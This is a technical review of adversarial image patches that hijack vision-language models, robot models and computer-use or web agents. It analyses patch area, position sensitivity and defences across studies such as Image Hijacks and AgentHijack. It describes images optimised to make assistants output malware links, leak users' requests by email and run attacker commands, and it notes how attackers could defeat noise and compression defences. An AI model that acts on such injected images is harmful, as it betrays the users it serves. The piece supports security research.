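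The linear model from the discussion of patch area gives a rough idea of why a patch needs more area to transfer to another model. If only a share ρ of the patch's influence carries over, it needs 1/ρ times the area. It needs twice the area when half the influence carries over, and no patch that fits in the image is large enough when ρ is close to zero. The results of Lu and colleagues for π0 look like a case of low ρ. Their patch covered 5% of the image and lowered π0's task success only from 92.0% to between 83.5% and 86.0%, depending on the footage used to optimise it.

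An attacker without access to gradients does not necessarily need a larger patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also tested a version of DURA that sees only the actions the robot model returns and estimates from them how to change the patch, using up to 204,800 queries per patch. OpenVLA failed 86.0% of its tasks under this attack, compared with 100% under the white-box attack and 39.5% with an ordinary picture. On π0-FAST, a relative of π0, both versions of the attack caused failure in every trial. An attacker who can query the real target many times may therefore succeed with a patch about as small as a white-box one, while an attacker who has to optimise on a different model needs a larger patch or fails.

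## The experiment that compared stationary and moving patches

The figures of 7% and 51% come from *Image Hijacks*, in which Bailey and colleagues optimised images that make a vision-language model output text chosen by the attacker, whatever the user asks. They tested stationary and moving patches on the same model with the same success criteria, which avoids most of the problems of comparing patches from different studies. The final version, published in 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference, added another kind of attack and tests of two simple defences to the 2023 preprint.

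### What the model had to write

The experiment used LLaVA, an open vision-language model. This version joins an image encoder from CLIP to Llama 2 Chat, a language model with 13 billion weights. The encoder divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. The researchers had white-box access to the model.

The experiment's imagined scenario was a model working as a personal assistant that looks at screenshots and can send email. An attacker who controls one part of a web page knows roughly where a picture will appear in the screenshot, so they can use a stationary patch. An attacker who uploads a picture to an image-sharing forum doesn't know where it will appear, so the patch has to work anywhere in the screenshot.

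The first of the experiment's two goals for patches was to make the model output the sentence "Download the guide at malware.com for an interactive tour!" An attempt succeeded only if the model's whole output matched this sentence exactly, apart from spaces at either end. The researchers chose this strict criterion because a garbled web address would be useless to the attacker and a strange sentence might make the user suspicious.

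The second goal was to leak the user's request. The model had to write a call to an email function, addressed to the attacker, with the request in the body of the message. The format of the call had to be exact, but the body could contain extra words. For example, the attempt still succeeded if the model put "Assistant:" in front of the request, but it failed if the model wrote "EmailAPICall" instead of "EmailAPI". With an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the success rate was 0% for both goals.

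### One loss for thousands of requests

Behaviour Matching, the method for making these images, starts with a function B that gives the desired output for each user request c. It then looks for the image x that minimises a sum over many requests:

minimise over x: Σ over c of L( M(x, c), B(c) )

M(x, c) is the model's predictions given the image and the request. L is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of the sum of log-probabilities described earlier for text targets. B(c) is the same for every request when the target is the fixed sentence, but for the leak it contains the request itself. The image therefore has to make the model copy whatever the user wrote into a template, and making one particular string probable is not enough.

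In the patch experiments, the attacker could change only a square of pixels on a screenshot of a travel website. For a moving patch, the researchers also averaged the loss over random positions, as in expectation over transformation, and then tested the patch at new random positions.

The requests came from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with model-written answers. Each optimisation ran for at most 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The researchers kept the version of the image that did best on 100 requests held out from the optimisation, then measured its success on another 1,000.

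Optimising over many requests matters because an image made for one question often fails with another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Attention Hijacking*, 2026) used essentially the same loss but optimised for a single question, adding faint noise over whole images. On InternVL-2.5, a newer vision-language model, the image produced the target response 92.8% of the time with that question, 34.1% with similar questions and 3.5% with unrelated ones.

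### The results for each patch size

The table gives the success rate for every patch that Bailey and colleagues tested, with patch area calculated for a 224 by 224 pixel image. The last row shows the attack with no limits, in which the attacker controls every pixel.

| Patch | Side in pixels | Patch area | Fixed sentence | Leaked request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 40 | 3.2% | 0% | 0% |
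| Stationary | 60 | 7.2% | 95% | 4% |
| Stationary | 80 | 12.8% | 100% | 79% |
| Stationary | 100 | 19.9% | 100% | 92% |
| Moving | 120 | 28.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving | 160 | 51.0% | 98% | 0% |
| Moving | 200 | 79.7% | 99% | 36% |
| Whole image | 224 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers did not test any size with both kinds of patch, but the results still show a large gap. The stationary patch of 100 pixels always produced the sentence, while the 120-pixel moving patch they found never did, although it covered 44% more area. Since the screenshot was always the same, the best stationary patch of 120 pixels would do at least as well as the smaller one, so it would also succeed every time.

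An unknown position lowers the success rate even more clearly for the leak. A 200-pixel patch can shift by at most 24 pixels along each axis, so it always covers a central square that makes up 62% of the image. Yet it leaked the request in only 36% of tests, compared with 92% for a stationary patch with a quarter of its area.

### How much more area a moving patch needs

The figures of 7% and 51% are the smallest tested sizes that worked for the fixed sentence, and dividing one area by the other gives a ratio of 7.1. The true thresholds lie somewhere between the tested sizes. If success rises with size, a stationary patch reaches 50% success at a side of between 40 and 60 pixels, and a moving patch reaches it between 120 and 160. The ratio of the two areas therefore has these limits:

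lowest ratio = 120² / 60² = 4

highest ratio = 160² / 40² = 16

For the leak, a stationary patch reached 50% success with a side between 60 and 80 pixels. The moving patch was still at 36% with a side of 200 pixels, so the ratio of their areas at 50% success must be greater than 200² / 80² = 6.25. A moving patch with a side of 224 pixels would fill the image, making it the same as the attack with no limits, which always succeeded. The ratio can therefore be at most 224² / 60², or about 13.9.

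A ratio of 7 or 10 would fit both goals, but it shouldn't be treated as a constant, because no patch can cover more than the whole image. If another goal needed a stationary patch covering 20% of the image, a moving patch with seven times the area would have to cover 140%. For goals that are hard enough, either the ratio is smaller or the attack with a moving patch is impossible.

By the same calculation, leaking the request, the harder goal, takes up to four times as much area as the fixed sentence for stationary patches, and between 1.6 and 3.5 times as much for moving patches. In this experiment, an unknown position increased the required area at least as much as the change of goal did. The comparison between goals is less controlled than the one between positions, because the researchers used a step size of 3 for fixed-sentence patches and 0.3 for leak patches, but the same step size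 for stationary and moving patches with the same goal.

Bailey and colleagues also tested faint noise over the whole image. Their results can be used to check the linear model's rough rule that a patch covering 1% of the image has about as much effect as noise of 0.01 on every pixel. Noise of 2/255, or 0.8% of the pixel range, never produced the fixed sentence, while noise of 4/255, or 1.6%, produced it 94% of the time. A stationary patch needed to cover between 3.2% and 7.2% of the image, which is two to nine times what the model predicts, and a moving patch needed at least 18 times the predicted area. At least for this task, the linear model therefore overestimates the effect of patches, especially moving ones.

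### What a success rate of zero means

A 0% success rate in 1,000 test requests is good evidence that a particular patch succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time. But it doesn't prove that every patch of that size would fail, or even that this patch had no effect on the model.

As with the long commands for computer-use agents, small differences in accuracy per token turn into large differences in success. If the sentence has 13 tokens, a patch that gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others, produces the full sentence in only 1% of cases. At 99.6% per token, it does so in 95%. The share of the sentence the model got right would probably rise more gradually with patch area than the success rates in the table, which jump from 0% to 95% and from 0% to 98%. Requiring an exact match suits an attacker who needs a working web address, but it hides any partial influence of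 the smaller patches.

The limits of 4 and 16 also reflect what this optimiser achieved in 12 hours. A moving patch of 120 pixels has 11,025 possible positions, and the optimiser had the same 12 hours to find a pattern for all of them as for a single position. With more time, the 120-pixel moving patch might have worked, and the ratio for the fixed sentence could then be below 4. The 40-pixel stationary patch might equally have worked with more time, which would allow a ratio above 16.

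Bailey and colleagues report one result for each patch size, so we can't directly measure how much luck in the optimisation contributed. Their results for faint noise give some idea. The leak succeeded 80% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 4/255, but only 73% of the time when the limit was 8/255. Every image allowed under the tighter limit is also allowed under the looser one, so the best possible success rate can't be lower under the looser limit. The drop is also too large to come from the choice of 1,000 test requests alone, so the optimiser is the likely cause.

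In another test with faint noise, the researchers started from five different photographs, each with a different text template for the leak. The success rate averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Variation of this size could easily change a result of 79% or 36%, but it is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 98% unless some runs fail completely.

### Words and objects in the moving patches

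The moving patches also looked different from the stationary ones. Many made for the fixed sentence contained words from it, such as "malware", "guide" and "download". The 200-pixel patch had a shape like the Windows logo in one corner and a downward arrow, which might stand for a download. The 120-pixel patch contained what looked like a bug or other small creature. The researchers found no such features in stationary patches or in images with no limits on the pixels.

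They hypothesize that a stationary patch can exploit quirks of the model that depend on exact position, while a moving patch has to use features that the model interprets the same way everywhere. Pavlitskaya and colleagues saw something similar in their patches against object detectors, whose patterns became "more sophisticated" when they switched from a fixed position to random ones. The two studies used different models and goals, so the change in appearance is less likely to be peculiar to LLaVA.

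The words are less surprising because LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, which typographic attacks can mislead, especially when the text covers much of the image. A moving patch for LLaVA may therefore be partly a typographic attack, even though the optimiser was not set up to produce text. Testing a patch of the same size with the target sentence typed on it would show how much of the effect comes from readable words. Legible text could make the model describe or repeat the sentence, but for the attack to succeed, the model must also ignore the user's request and write nothing else.

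The creature appeared in the patch that scored 0%, which counts against the simplest version of this hypothesis. Recognisable features can evidently emerge without a successful attack. They may result from optimising over many positions, whether or not they control the output. The evidence also comes from people looking at finished patches, and people readily see faces and logos in noise. A stronger test would blur or erase only the words in a successful patch and measure how far the success rate falls.

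### Noise and compression

The final version of *Image Hijacks* tests whether simple changes to the image stop the attack. The first defence adds a random amount between 0 and *a* to the pixel values and clips anything above 1, so a larger *a* makes the noise stronger and the picture brighter. The second saves the image as a JPEG at lower and lower quality, which discards fine detail. Both tests used images optimised for the fixed sentence, and only a small set of requests to limit the computing needed.

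Bailey and colleagues found that moving patches kept working under heavy noise and strong compression. Attacks that add faint noise to the whole image withstood the defence's added noise better when they had looser limits. The researchers suggest that the words and objects in moving patches may drive the attack, since people can still recognise them in a noisy picture.

Size could explain the result just as well. The moving patches that worked covered at least 51% of the image, while the largest stationary patch covered 20%. An attack with more pixels can repeat or spread its signal, so that random errors in individual pixels partly cancel out. Optimising for many positions may also help, because a pattern that succeeds at the 4,225 positions available to a 160-pixel patch must already survive many small changes in how the encoder's squares divide it up. Testing a stationary 160-pixel patch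 with the same noise and compression could help separate these explanations. If the stationary patch failed where the moving one survived, area alone could not explain the difference.

None of the attacks was optimised to withstand the defences, so they could probably do better. An attacker could add random noise and a differentiable approximation of JPEG compression to the optimisation, as attackers already do with changes in position and lighting. The results are discouraging for defenders because the attack that needs the most area, and is therefore the easiest for a person to see, is also hard to remove with basic image processing.

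### How far the result extends

The patch comparison covers one model, four stationary sizes and three moving ones. The background was a single screenshot, so the patches were universal across requests but not across images. This could matter a great deal, because Aichberger and colleagues later found that image regions optimised on one screenshot never worked on others unless the optimisation included several. The stationary patches also occupied only one location. If that location was unusually good or bad for an attacker, the ratio for an average location would be different.

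The researchers did not test patches for two other attacks, jailbreaks and disinformation. A jailbreak makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, and they assumed that the user carries out this attack and so controls the whole image. A disinformation attack makes the model answer as if a false claim were true, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. For this attack they used Prompt Matching, which optimises an image so that the model's output probabilities resemble those it would produce when given a particular text prompt.

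The results for the fixed sentence may be a poor guide to the patch area needed for a jailbreak. Jailbreaks succeeded 92% of the time with faint noise of 8/255 or 16/255, but only 64% of the time with no limits on the pixels. The loss favoured images that made the model start its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". Without pixel limits, the optimiser often produced images that made the model write this phrase and then stop, which did not count as a success. A larger patch could have the same problem.

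The attacks also don't transfer to other models. In their preprint, Bailey and colleagues conjectured that images optimised on open models would also work on closed ones. In the final version, the success rate on a model left out of the optimisation was 0%, and they left open whether ensembles of other sizes would help. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), which involved two of the same researchers, tested more than 40 models with jailbreaks that used the whole image. Transfer was rare, and only partial even between some models that started from identical weights. If moving patches depend on words and objects, they ought to transfer better than stationary patches, because many models can read text in images. Comparing how well the two kinds transfer would therefore also test the hypothesis about their features.

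### Tests on newer models

No study appears to have repeated the comparison on a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026, so the areas of 7% and 51% come only from a 2023 model. Later work shows that the underlying attack still succeeds on newer models. Wang and colleagues added a loss term that makes the words of the response draw more on the image and less on the question. They optimised for one question, but their images also produced the set response to unrelated questions 95.7% of the time on InternVL-2.5 and 66.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. These images had faint noise across the whole image, so the results don't show how large a patch would have to be.

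The required area probably differs between newer models as well. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested another attack on whole images, in which a manipulated picture must influence a later answer in a long conversation. Qwen3-VL was generally more robust to it than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL. If the same holds for patches, an attack on the newer model would need a larger patch to reach the same success rate, but this would not determine the ratio between stationary and moving patch sizes.

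*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes attacks on robots with moving patches of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image. The patches are optimised on the vision-language model from which a robot model was developed, and the program draws their positions uniformly at random, much as in the LLaVA experiment. They have a tenth of the area of the patch that made LLaVA output the sentence, but the two sizes aren't comparable because interfering with a robot's movements is a different goal from producing an exact text.

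*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the later experiment closest to the stationary half of the comparison. It used patches at fixed positions to make computer-use agents write commands, and attacked five models, including two versions of Qwen3.5. It also moved a patch optimised for one position to new positions, which measures how precisely the patch has to be placed, but it did not optimise any patches for random positions.

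## What happens when a patch is shifted

The LLaVA experiment optimised separate patches for known and unknown positions. A more direct way to measure how much a patch depends on its position is to move a finished stationary patch without changing its pixels and test it again. Most patches fail after a very small move. Gu and colleagues cite an early example from Karmon and colleagues, whose patches for a single photograph stopped working on a convolutional network when shifted by one pixel.

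### One pixel and one token

Gu and colleagues repeated the test with their one-token patches, shifting the finished patches by 1 pixel, 16 pixels (one token) or 32 pixels. The table gives the share of photographs the models misclassified. The first row comes from their main test, in which the patches stayed in place.

| Shift | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
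| None | 30.6% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.3% |
| 1 pixel, one axis | 0.06% | 0.22% | 0.27% | 2.54% |
| 1 pixel, both axes | 0.08% | 0.15% | 0.21% | 2.11% |
| 16 pixels, one axis | 0.31% | 0.46% | 8.43% | 29.15% |
| 16 pixels, both axes | 0.35% | 0.49% | 4.97% | 21.23% |
| 32 pixels, one axis | 0.48% | 0.56% | 4.26% | 18.19% |

A one-pixel shift removes nearly all of a patch's effect on all four models. On the two vision transformers, a shift of 16 pixels, or one whole token, does less damage than a shift of one pixel. The paper calls patches shifted by a whole token "highly effective". That description fits DeiT-tiny, where they keep almost half of their original success rate, better than DeiT-small, where they keep about a seventh. The difference may arise because DeiT-tiny is easier to fool. The optimiser needed an average of 65 steps for a successful attack on DeiT-tiny, compared with 294 on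 DeiT-small, so after the full 10,000 steps the DeiT-tiny patches probably exceeded the strength they needed by a wider margin.

Against ResNet-50, a patch shifted by exactly 32 pixels succeeds less than 0.5% of the time. This is surprising at first, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. ResNet-50 shrinks its internal grid by a factor of 32, so the shifted patch should produce much the same features one cell further along. The optimiser probably fitted each patch to the part of the photograph around it. Each of the network's final features depends on a window larger than the whole image, so a shifted patch combines with different surroundings.

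### What a shift does to a token

A vision transformer makes a token from a square of the image by multiplying the square's pixel values by a fixed matrix and adding a vector for its place in the grid:

token at place k = W · p + b_k

For a 16-by-16 square, p is a list of 768 numbers. If the patch moves by exactly one square, p stays the same and b_k changes, so the token changes only by the difference between the two place vectors.

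If the patch moves by one pixel, every value in p moves one place along and is multiplied by the weights for the neighbouring position. A column of 16 patch pixels also moves into the next square, and a column of the photograph replaces it. For a smooth region such as sky, this hardly matters because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal. An optimised patch often looks like noise, with large differences between neighbours, so W · p can change greatly.

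Misalignment also reduces the number of tokens the patch fills completely. A square patch with sides of 16k pixels fills k² tokens when it is aligned with the grid, k(k − 1) when it is misaligned along one axis, and (k − 1)² when it is misaligned along both.

| Patch side | Aligned | Off along one axis | Off along both axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 pixels | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 48 pixels | 9 | 6 | 4 |
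| 64 pixels | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| 80 pixels | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| 112 pixels | 49 | 42 | 36 |

Gu and colleagues found that a shift also matters a great deal for large patches, although by this count it should matter much less than for small ones. They tested patches of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, which fool the models almost every time in their original positions. After a shift of four pixels along one axis, the success rate was 5.25% on DeiT-small and 12.75% on DeiT-tiny, even though 42 of the 49 tokens still contained only patch pixels. After a shift of 16 pixels, it was 34.5% on DeiT-small and 54% on DeiT-tiny.

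The number of complete tokens does not determine whether a finished patch still works after a shift, because moving the patch four pixels changed the contents of all 42. The remaining errors may have little to do with the patch's pattern. ResNet50 made about 6% errors whether the large patch moved by 4, 16 or 64 pixels, as expected if the patch were just hiding a quarter of the picture. On DeiT-small, a large patch made for a different photograph caused 13.4% errors, more than the correct patch caused when it was four pixels out of place.

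### The part that attention plays

The formula explains why a token can stay largely unchanged when the patch moves, but not why one token should affect the whole prediction. Gu and colleagues attribute this wider effect to attention. The other tokens attend to the patch because of its key vector, which comes mostly from its contents. A patch that moves by a whole square has the same contents, so it still draws most of that attention.

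To check whether patches attract attention, they computed the gradient of the correct label's score for every pixel of an attacked image and recorded how often the largest value lay inside the patch. The patch covers 0.5% of the image but contained the largest gradient in 8.3% of cases on DeiT-small, compared with 0.17% on ResNet50. The patch therefore influences the transformer far more than its size would suggest, though the most influential pixel is usually outside it.

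Results from Mixer also suggest that attention, more than the grid, makes the transformers easy to attack. Mixer cuts the image into the same kind of squares but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. A one-square patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet50 and half as often as DeiT-small. The shift tests cover only the DeiT and ResNet models, but testing Mixer could separate the two explanations. When a patch moves to another square, Mixer applies different mixing weights to it, so if attention keeps a patch effective after a whole-token shift, patches on Mixer should fail after one.

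The same study made a separate patch for every square in the grid and mapped the success rates. The rates were similar everywhere on the DeiT models, even when the object was in the centre of the photograph. On the ResNets they were highest in the centre, even when the object was in a corner. An attacker targeting a DeiT model can therefore optimise a patch for any square with about equal success, but can't then move it by even one pixel.

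### Patches made for positions off the grid

Shifting a patch takes it off the grid and away from the position it was optimised for. The change of position seems to matter much more. When Gu and colleagues placed single patches at random without aligning them to the grid, the success rate on DeiT-small fell only from 61.5% to 47.9%. These patches must have been optimised in those positions and kept there, since patches moved off the grid after optimisation succeeded less than 0.3% of the time.

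Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tested the most extreme misalignment. They centred 16-by-16 patches on the points where four token squares meet, so that each patch covered a quarter of each of four tokens, and compared them with patches that each filled one token. For each photograph, they optimised a patch briefly at all 196 aligned positions and all 169 intersections, kept the most promising fifth of each kind, and optimised those for another 480 steps. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs when the attacker could use the best position.

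| Model | Training | Aligned | At intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| XCiT-S | Ordinary | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| DeiT-S | Adversarial | 24.7% | 22.5% |
| XCiT-S | Adversarial | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 15.3% | 17.4% |

XCiT is a transformer that also contains convolutional layers. The adversarial training used faint noise over the whole image, not patches.

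On the ordinary DeiT-S, patches aligned with the token grid pushed the loss much higher than shifted ones, but aligned and shifted patches both fooled the model on every photograph. An attacker who knows the position and optimises well doesn't need a patch that completely covers even one token.

Croce and Hein go further and argue that attackers do better to spread a patch over several tokens. The evidence for this is thin. The two placements tie on the ordinary DeiT-S, and the advantage on the ordinary XCiT-S is 18 photographs in 1,000. The two figures for ResNet-50 differ by 2.1 percentage points, about as large as any difference in the table, even though ResNet-50 has no token grid.

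Croce and Hein's attack was also stronger than earlier ones. With a 16-pixel patch in the top left corner, it reduced the accuracy of DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, to 0%, compared with 13.1% under the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues. Part of the drop from 61.5% to 47.9% in the random-placement test could therefore reflect a harder search instead of a real limit on patches off the grid.

### One pattern for random positions

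Neither experiment required a single patch to work in many positions. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, set out to make such a patch because earlier patches for vision transformers had to line up with the grid. A small generator network with five convolutional layers turns random noise into a patch, which is pasted into a photograph at a random position. The vision transformer under attack then classifies the result. Training adjusts only the generator, to raise the probability that the transformer assigns to a chosen label.

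These patches are universal, targeted and moving. A random position lines up with a 16-pixel grid on both axes less than 0.5% of the time, so almost every test placed the patch off the grid.

| Patch side | Patch area | Complete 16-pixel tokens at any position | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 4.6% | at least 4 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 59.5% |
| 64 pixels | 8.2% | at least 9 | 69.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
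| 80 pixels | 12.8% | at least 16 | 97.1% | 88.7% | 99.6% |

On ViT-B/16, the success rate rises from 6.7% to 69.6% when the patch's area grows by a factor of 1.8. The patches in the shift tests therefore failed after moving one pixel because of how the attacker made them. When the optimisation uses random positions, one pattern can work against a vision transformer from nearly anywhere in the image while covering 13% of it. The moving patch that made LLaVA write a full sentence needed 51%, but choosing one label out of 1,000 is a much easier goal. Shao kept the best patch from 40 rounds of training and does not describe a separate set of test images, so the rates may be somewhat too high.

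Shao attributes this success to using a generator rather than optimising patches directly with gradients, but the random placement may matter more. Training the generator also uses gradients through the attacked model, and Shao does not test the natural control, which is directly optimised patches at random positions. Brown and colleagues had already optimised patches that way for convolutional networks in 2017.

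These patches also tolerate changes in colour and brightness. Shifting the colours of a patch for ViT-B/16 lowered its success rate only from 91.6% to about 91%, and a patch with half the brightness range kept over 80% of its success. Their success evidently depends more on texture than on exact pixel values.

Gu and colleagues could not recognise anything in a patch optimised for one photograph and one position. When they varied the photograph and position at every optimisation step, they could make out the target object or parts of it, on both DeiT and ResNet. They conclude that recognisable patterns depend more on the attack than on the model. This supports the observation that LLaVA's moving patches contained words and objects while its stationary ones did not, although Gu and colleagues varied the photographs as well as the positions.

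### Two opposite results for Swin

Swin is a vision transformer in which each token at first exchanges information only with others in a local window, and the windows shift from layer to layer. Gu and colleagues found it about as robust as convolutional networks. They suggest that a single patch cannot capture attention across the whole image when attention is local. In Shao's tests, Swin was the least robust of the three models at every patch size, and the gap was widest for the smallest patch. Shao attributes this to Swin emphasising low-level features, which an earlier study linked to lower adversarial robustness.

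Both results can be right because the attacks differ in almost every respect. Gu and colleagues used patches of 16 by 16 pixels, made each one for a single photograph, aligned it exactly with the grid, and counted any wrong label as a success. The standard Swin models cut the image into squares of 4 by 4 pixels and group them into windows 28 pixels wide. A 16-pixel patch touches at most four of the 64 windows and covers no more than a third of any of them, so local attention may limit its influence. Shao's smallest patch is 48 pixels wide and touches between four and nine windows.

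The smaller squares may also make attacks at random positions easier. Wherever a 48-pixel patch lands, it contains at least 121 complete 4-pixel tokens, or 84% of its area. On ViT-B/16, the same patch may contain only four complete tokens, or 44% of its area. Gu and colleagues' aligned patches had no such guarantee of complete tokens on ViT when shifted. This explanation is untested, and training may also matter. In another of their experiments, a ResNet18 with one extra normalisation technique misclassified 51.3% of attacked images, and with two it misclassified 71.1%. A fair test would train Swin and ViT in the same way and attack both with patches of several sizes, on and off the grid.

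### Screens that change around a fixed patch

In a computer-use agent's screenshots, the attacker's picture may stay in place while everything around it changes. Aichberger and colleagues tested this with image regions covering about a seventh of the screen. A region optimised for one request and one screen always worked on that pair. With new requests on the same screen, the agent still produced the full command in 57% to 100% of cases when it always chose the most probable token. It never produced the full command on new screens.

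The region stayed in exactly the same position in all of these failures. On the desktop, only the positions of the icons changed, and on the social media page, only the other posts changed. The region was fitted to one screen, much as single-image patches are fitted to one photograph. Shifted patches may therefore perform poorly because their surroundings have changed as well as their position.

Optimising over 12 requests and 12 screens together solved the problem. On new requests and new screens, the resulting regions worked every time when the agent picked the most probable tokens, and 75% to 90% of the time when it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. The researchers also replaced the agent's screen parser, the program that draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and describes them in text. This changes both the image and the text the agent receives, but the regions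 still worked in 40% to 98% of cases when the agent picked the most probable tokens. However, the region stayed in the same place throughout, with the malicious post always first in the feed, so the patches were not made robust to being moved.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu and colleagues placed a patch of 700 by 500 screen pixels on web pages they controlled, with each pixel limited to a change of about 32 steps out of 255. As a control, they tested one patch at nine positions in a three-by-three grid, with the trained position in the middle. The model wrote the target command in 11 of 12 attempts at the trained position and in none of the 96 attempts across the other eight.

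If the attempts are independent, 0 successes in 96 attempts means the average success rate at those eight positions is probably below about 3%. Each position had only 12 attempts, so the rate at any one of them could still be as high as 22%. The paper's text does not give the distance between the positions, so the result does not show whether the patch fails after a shift of one pixel or only after a hundred. It also does not show whether a whole-token shift would weaken the attack less, as it does on DeiT. An agent usually resizes the screenshot before passing it to the model, so a one-pixel shift on the screen may be only a fraction of a pixel in the model's input.

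### Text, action and effect

The placement control counts only the words that the model wrote. For their main results, Liu and colleagues report three success rates, each stricter than the last:

1. The text rate is the share of cases in which the model's output contains the whole target command.
2. The action rate is the share in which the agent's software also reads that output as the intended action. The software only accepts certain formats, so a command buried in an explanation may not count.
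3. The effect rate is the share in which the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted, for example with a certain file copied or a service stopped. A program checks this at the end of each trial.

The experiment combined 15 attack goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks, giving 120 cases for each of five models. All trials ran on isolated machines.

| Model | Text | Action | Effect |
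|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The ranking of the models changes completely depending on which rate is used. UI-TARS is the most vulnerable when judged by its text, but the attack never had a real effect on it because it clicked in the wrong places or kept repeating actions. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting, and Aguvis often wrote malformed commands. These weaknesses would also interfere with ordinary work, so a more capable agent that wrote the same text could carry out more of it. In one successful trial, the agent carried out the attacker's command and then returned to the user's task, which would make the attack easy to miss.

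Small changes in the patch's image may explain part of the drop from 84.5% for text to 47.0% for action. Liu and colleagues say that page rendering, cropping, compression and minor layout changes all disturb the trained pattern. Their paper lists the text rate among the results on live pages but elsewhere describes it as an offline measure, and it reports cases in which the model wrote the command for a stored screenshot but only clicked somewhere on the live page. Part of the drop may therefore result from sensitivity to position.

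### Pages that rearrange themselves

An ordinary user who uploads a picture to a shop or a social network can't control where it appears or what appears around it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. They had a language model turn six real websites into empty templates, then filled these with thousands of real images and texts, and put the attacker's picture in a different place each time. The attacker's goal was to make an agent write an exact command to open a chosen web address.

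The Chameleon paper compares its attack with the method of Aichberger and colleagues, retrained using 12 handmade screenshots for each picture. Averaged over the six sites, the retrained method's success rate was between 5.8% and 11.1% on four models, while Chameleon's was between 16.6% and 50.1%. Chameleon optimises over a constant supply of simulated pages. When 100 collected screenshots replaced those pages, its average success rate fell from 32.6% to 16.7% on OS-Atlas, a model for operating computers, and from 50.1% to 34.0% on LLaVA-1.5.

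Varied training pages clearly help, although the comparison favours Chameleon because the test pages came from the same simulator. The attack still failed at least half the time on three of the four models, and it succeeded only about half the time on the fourth. A second part of the method rewards the model for attending to the attacker's picture. Removing this part lowered the success rate by 4.6 percentage points on OS-Atlas and 7.5 on LLaVA-1.5, so attention matters here as well, but less than the variety of pages.

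In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, either the new position or the new neighbours could have caused a failure. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. They attacked agents that receive a screenshot and a list of labelled page elements, then reply with the label of the element to click. The attacker adds faint noise to a product or profile photo to make the agent click the photo's listing.

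When an agent chooses items by their label in a list, shifting the picture can change the answer the attacker needs. If the picture moves from third place to first, its label may change from C to A, and a patch that still makes the agent answer "C" will make it click on someone else's product. The WebMirage attack therefore rebuilds the list for each placement during optimisation and optimises the patch to produce the label the picture has there.

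Han and colleagues ran the controlled test on 420 shopping tasks, each with exactly four suitable products on the page. The success rates are averages over five models.

| What changed after optimisation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One neighbouring picture | 97.4% |
| Three neighbouring pictures | 91.4% |
| Nothing (position test) | 96.8% |
| Position, three shifts | 85.6% |
| Position, three shifts, and neighbours | 80.0% |

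Moving the patch weakened the attack somewhat more than changing its neighbours did, but the attack kept most of its strength in both cases. An earlier attack, optimised on a single screenshot, succeeded in 8.0% to 19.7% of cases on familiar page layouts and in at most 5.5% on new ones. That attack targeted the agent's explanation instead of its click, so the difference between the two attacks is not all due to position.

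WebMirage has an easier task than a patch that could land on any pixel. The picture can appear only in a few slots of similar size, and the optimisation samples from those slots. The agent also chooses from a handful of labels, whereas Chameleon needs an exact web address. The 85.6% therefore applies to a moving patch with few possible positions and a short target. Size may still matter, since success was lowest on sites for home services (69% to 80% on familiar layouts), where the listings often have smaller pictures. Users of those sites also tend to ask for qualities that a photo can't show, such as experience, which may also weaken the attack.

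## Why a moving patch may need a larger area

In the LLaVA experiment, a patch that had to work at random positions needed between 4 and 16 times the area of a patch at a known position. The inequality given earlier shows that an unknown position can't make an attack easier, but it would also allow both patches to need the same area. One explanation for the extra area has three premises:

1. One pattern has to succeed at many positions.
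2. The model responds differently to the same pixels at different positions, so a change that helps at one position may do harm at another.
3. Extra pixels ease this conflict.

A moving patch must, by definition, succeed at many positions. If the model's responses to the patch differ between positions, and if extra pixels make the patch more effective, then a moving patch needs more area than a stationary one to reach the same success rate. The argument therefore depends on how large these two effects are.

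### A linear model of the conflict

Take a patch with n values, each between −1 and 1. At position j, the patch moves the model's output towards the attacker's target by a weighted sum, the gain:

gain at j = w₁ⱼp₁ + w₂ⱼp₂ + … + wₙⱼpₙ

An attacker who knows the position sets each value to 1 where the weight is positive and to −1 where it is negative, so every weight contributes its absolute value.

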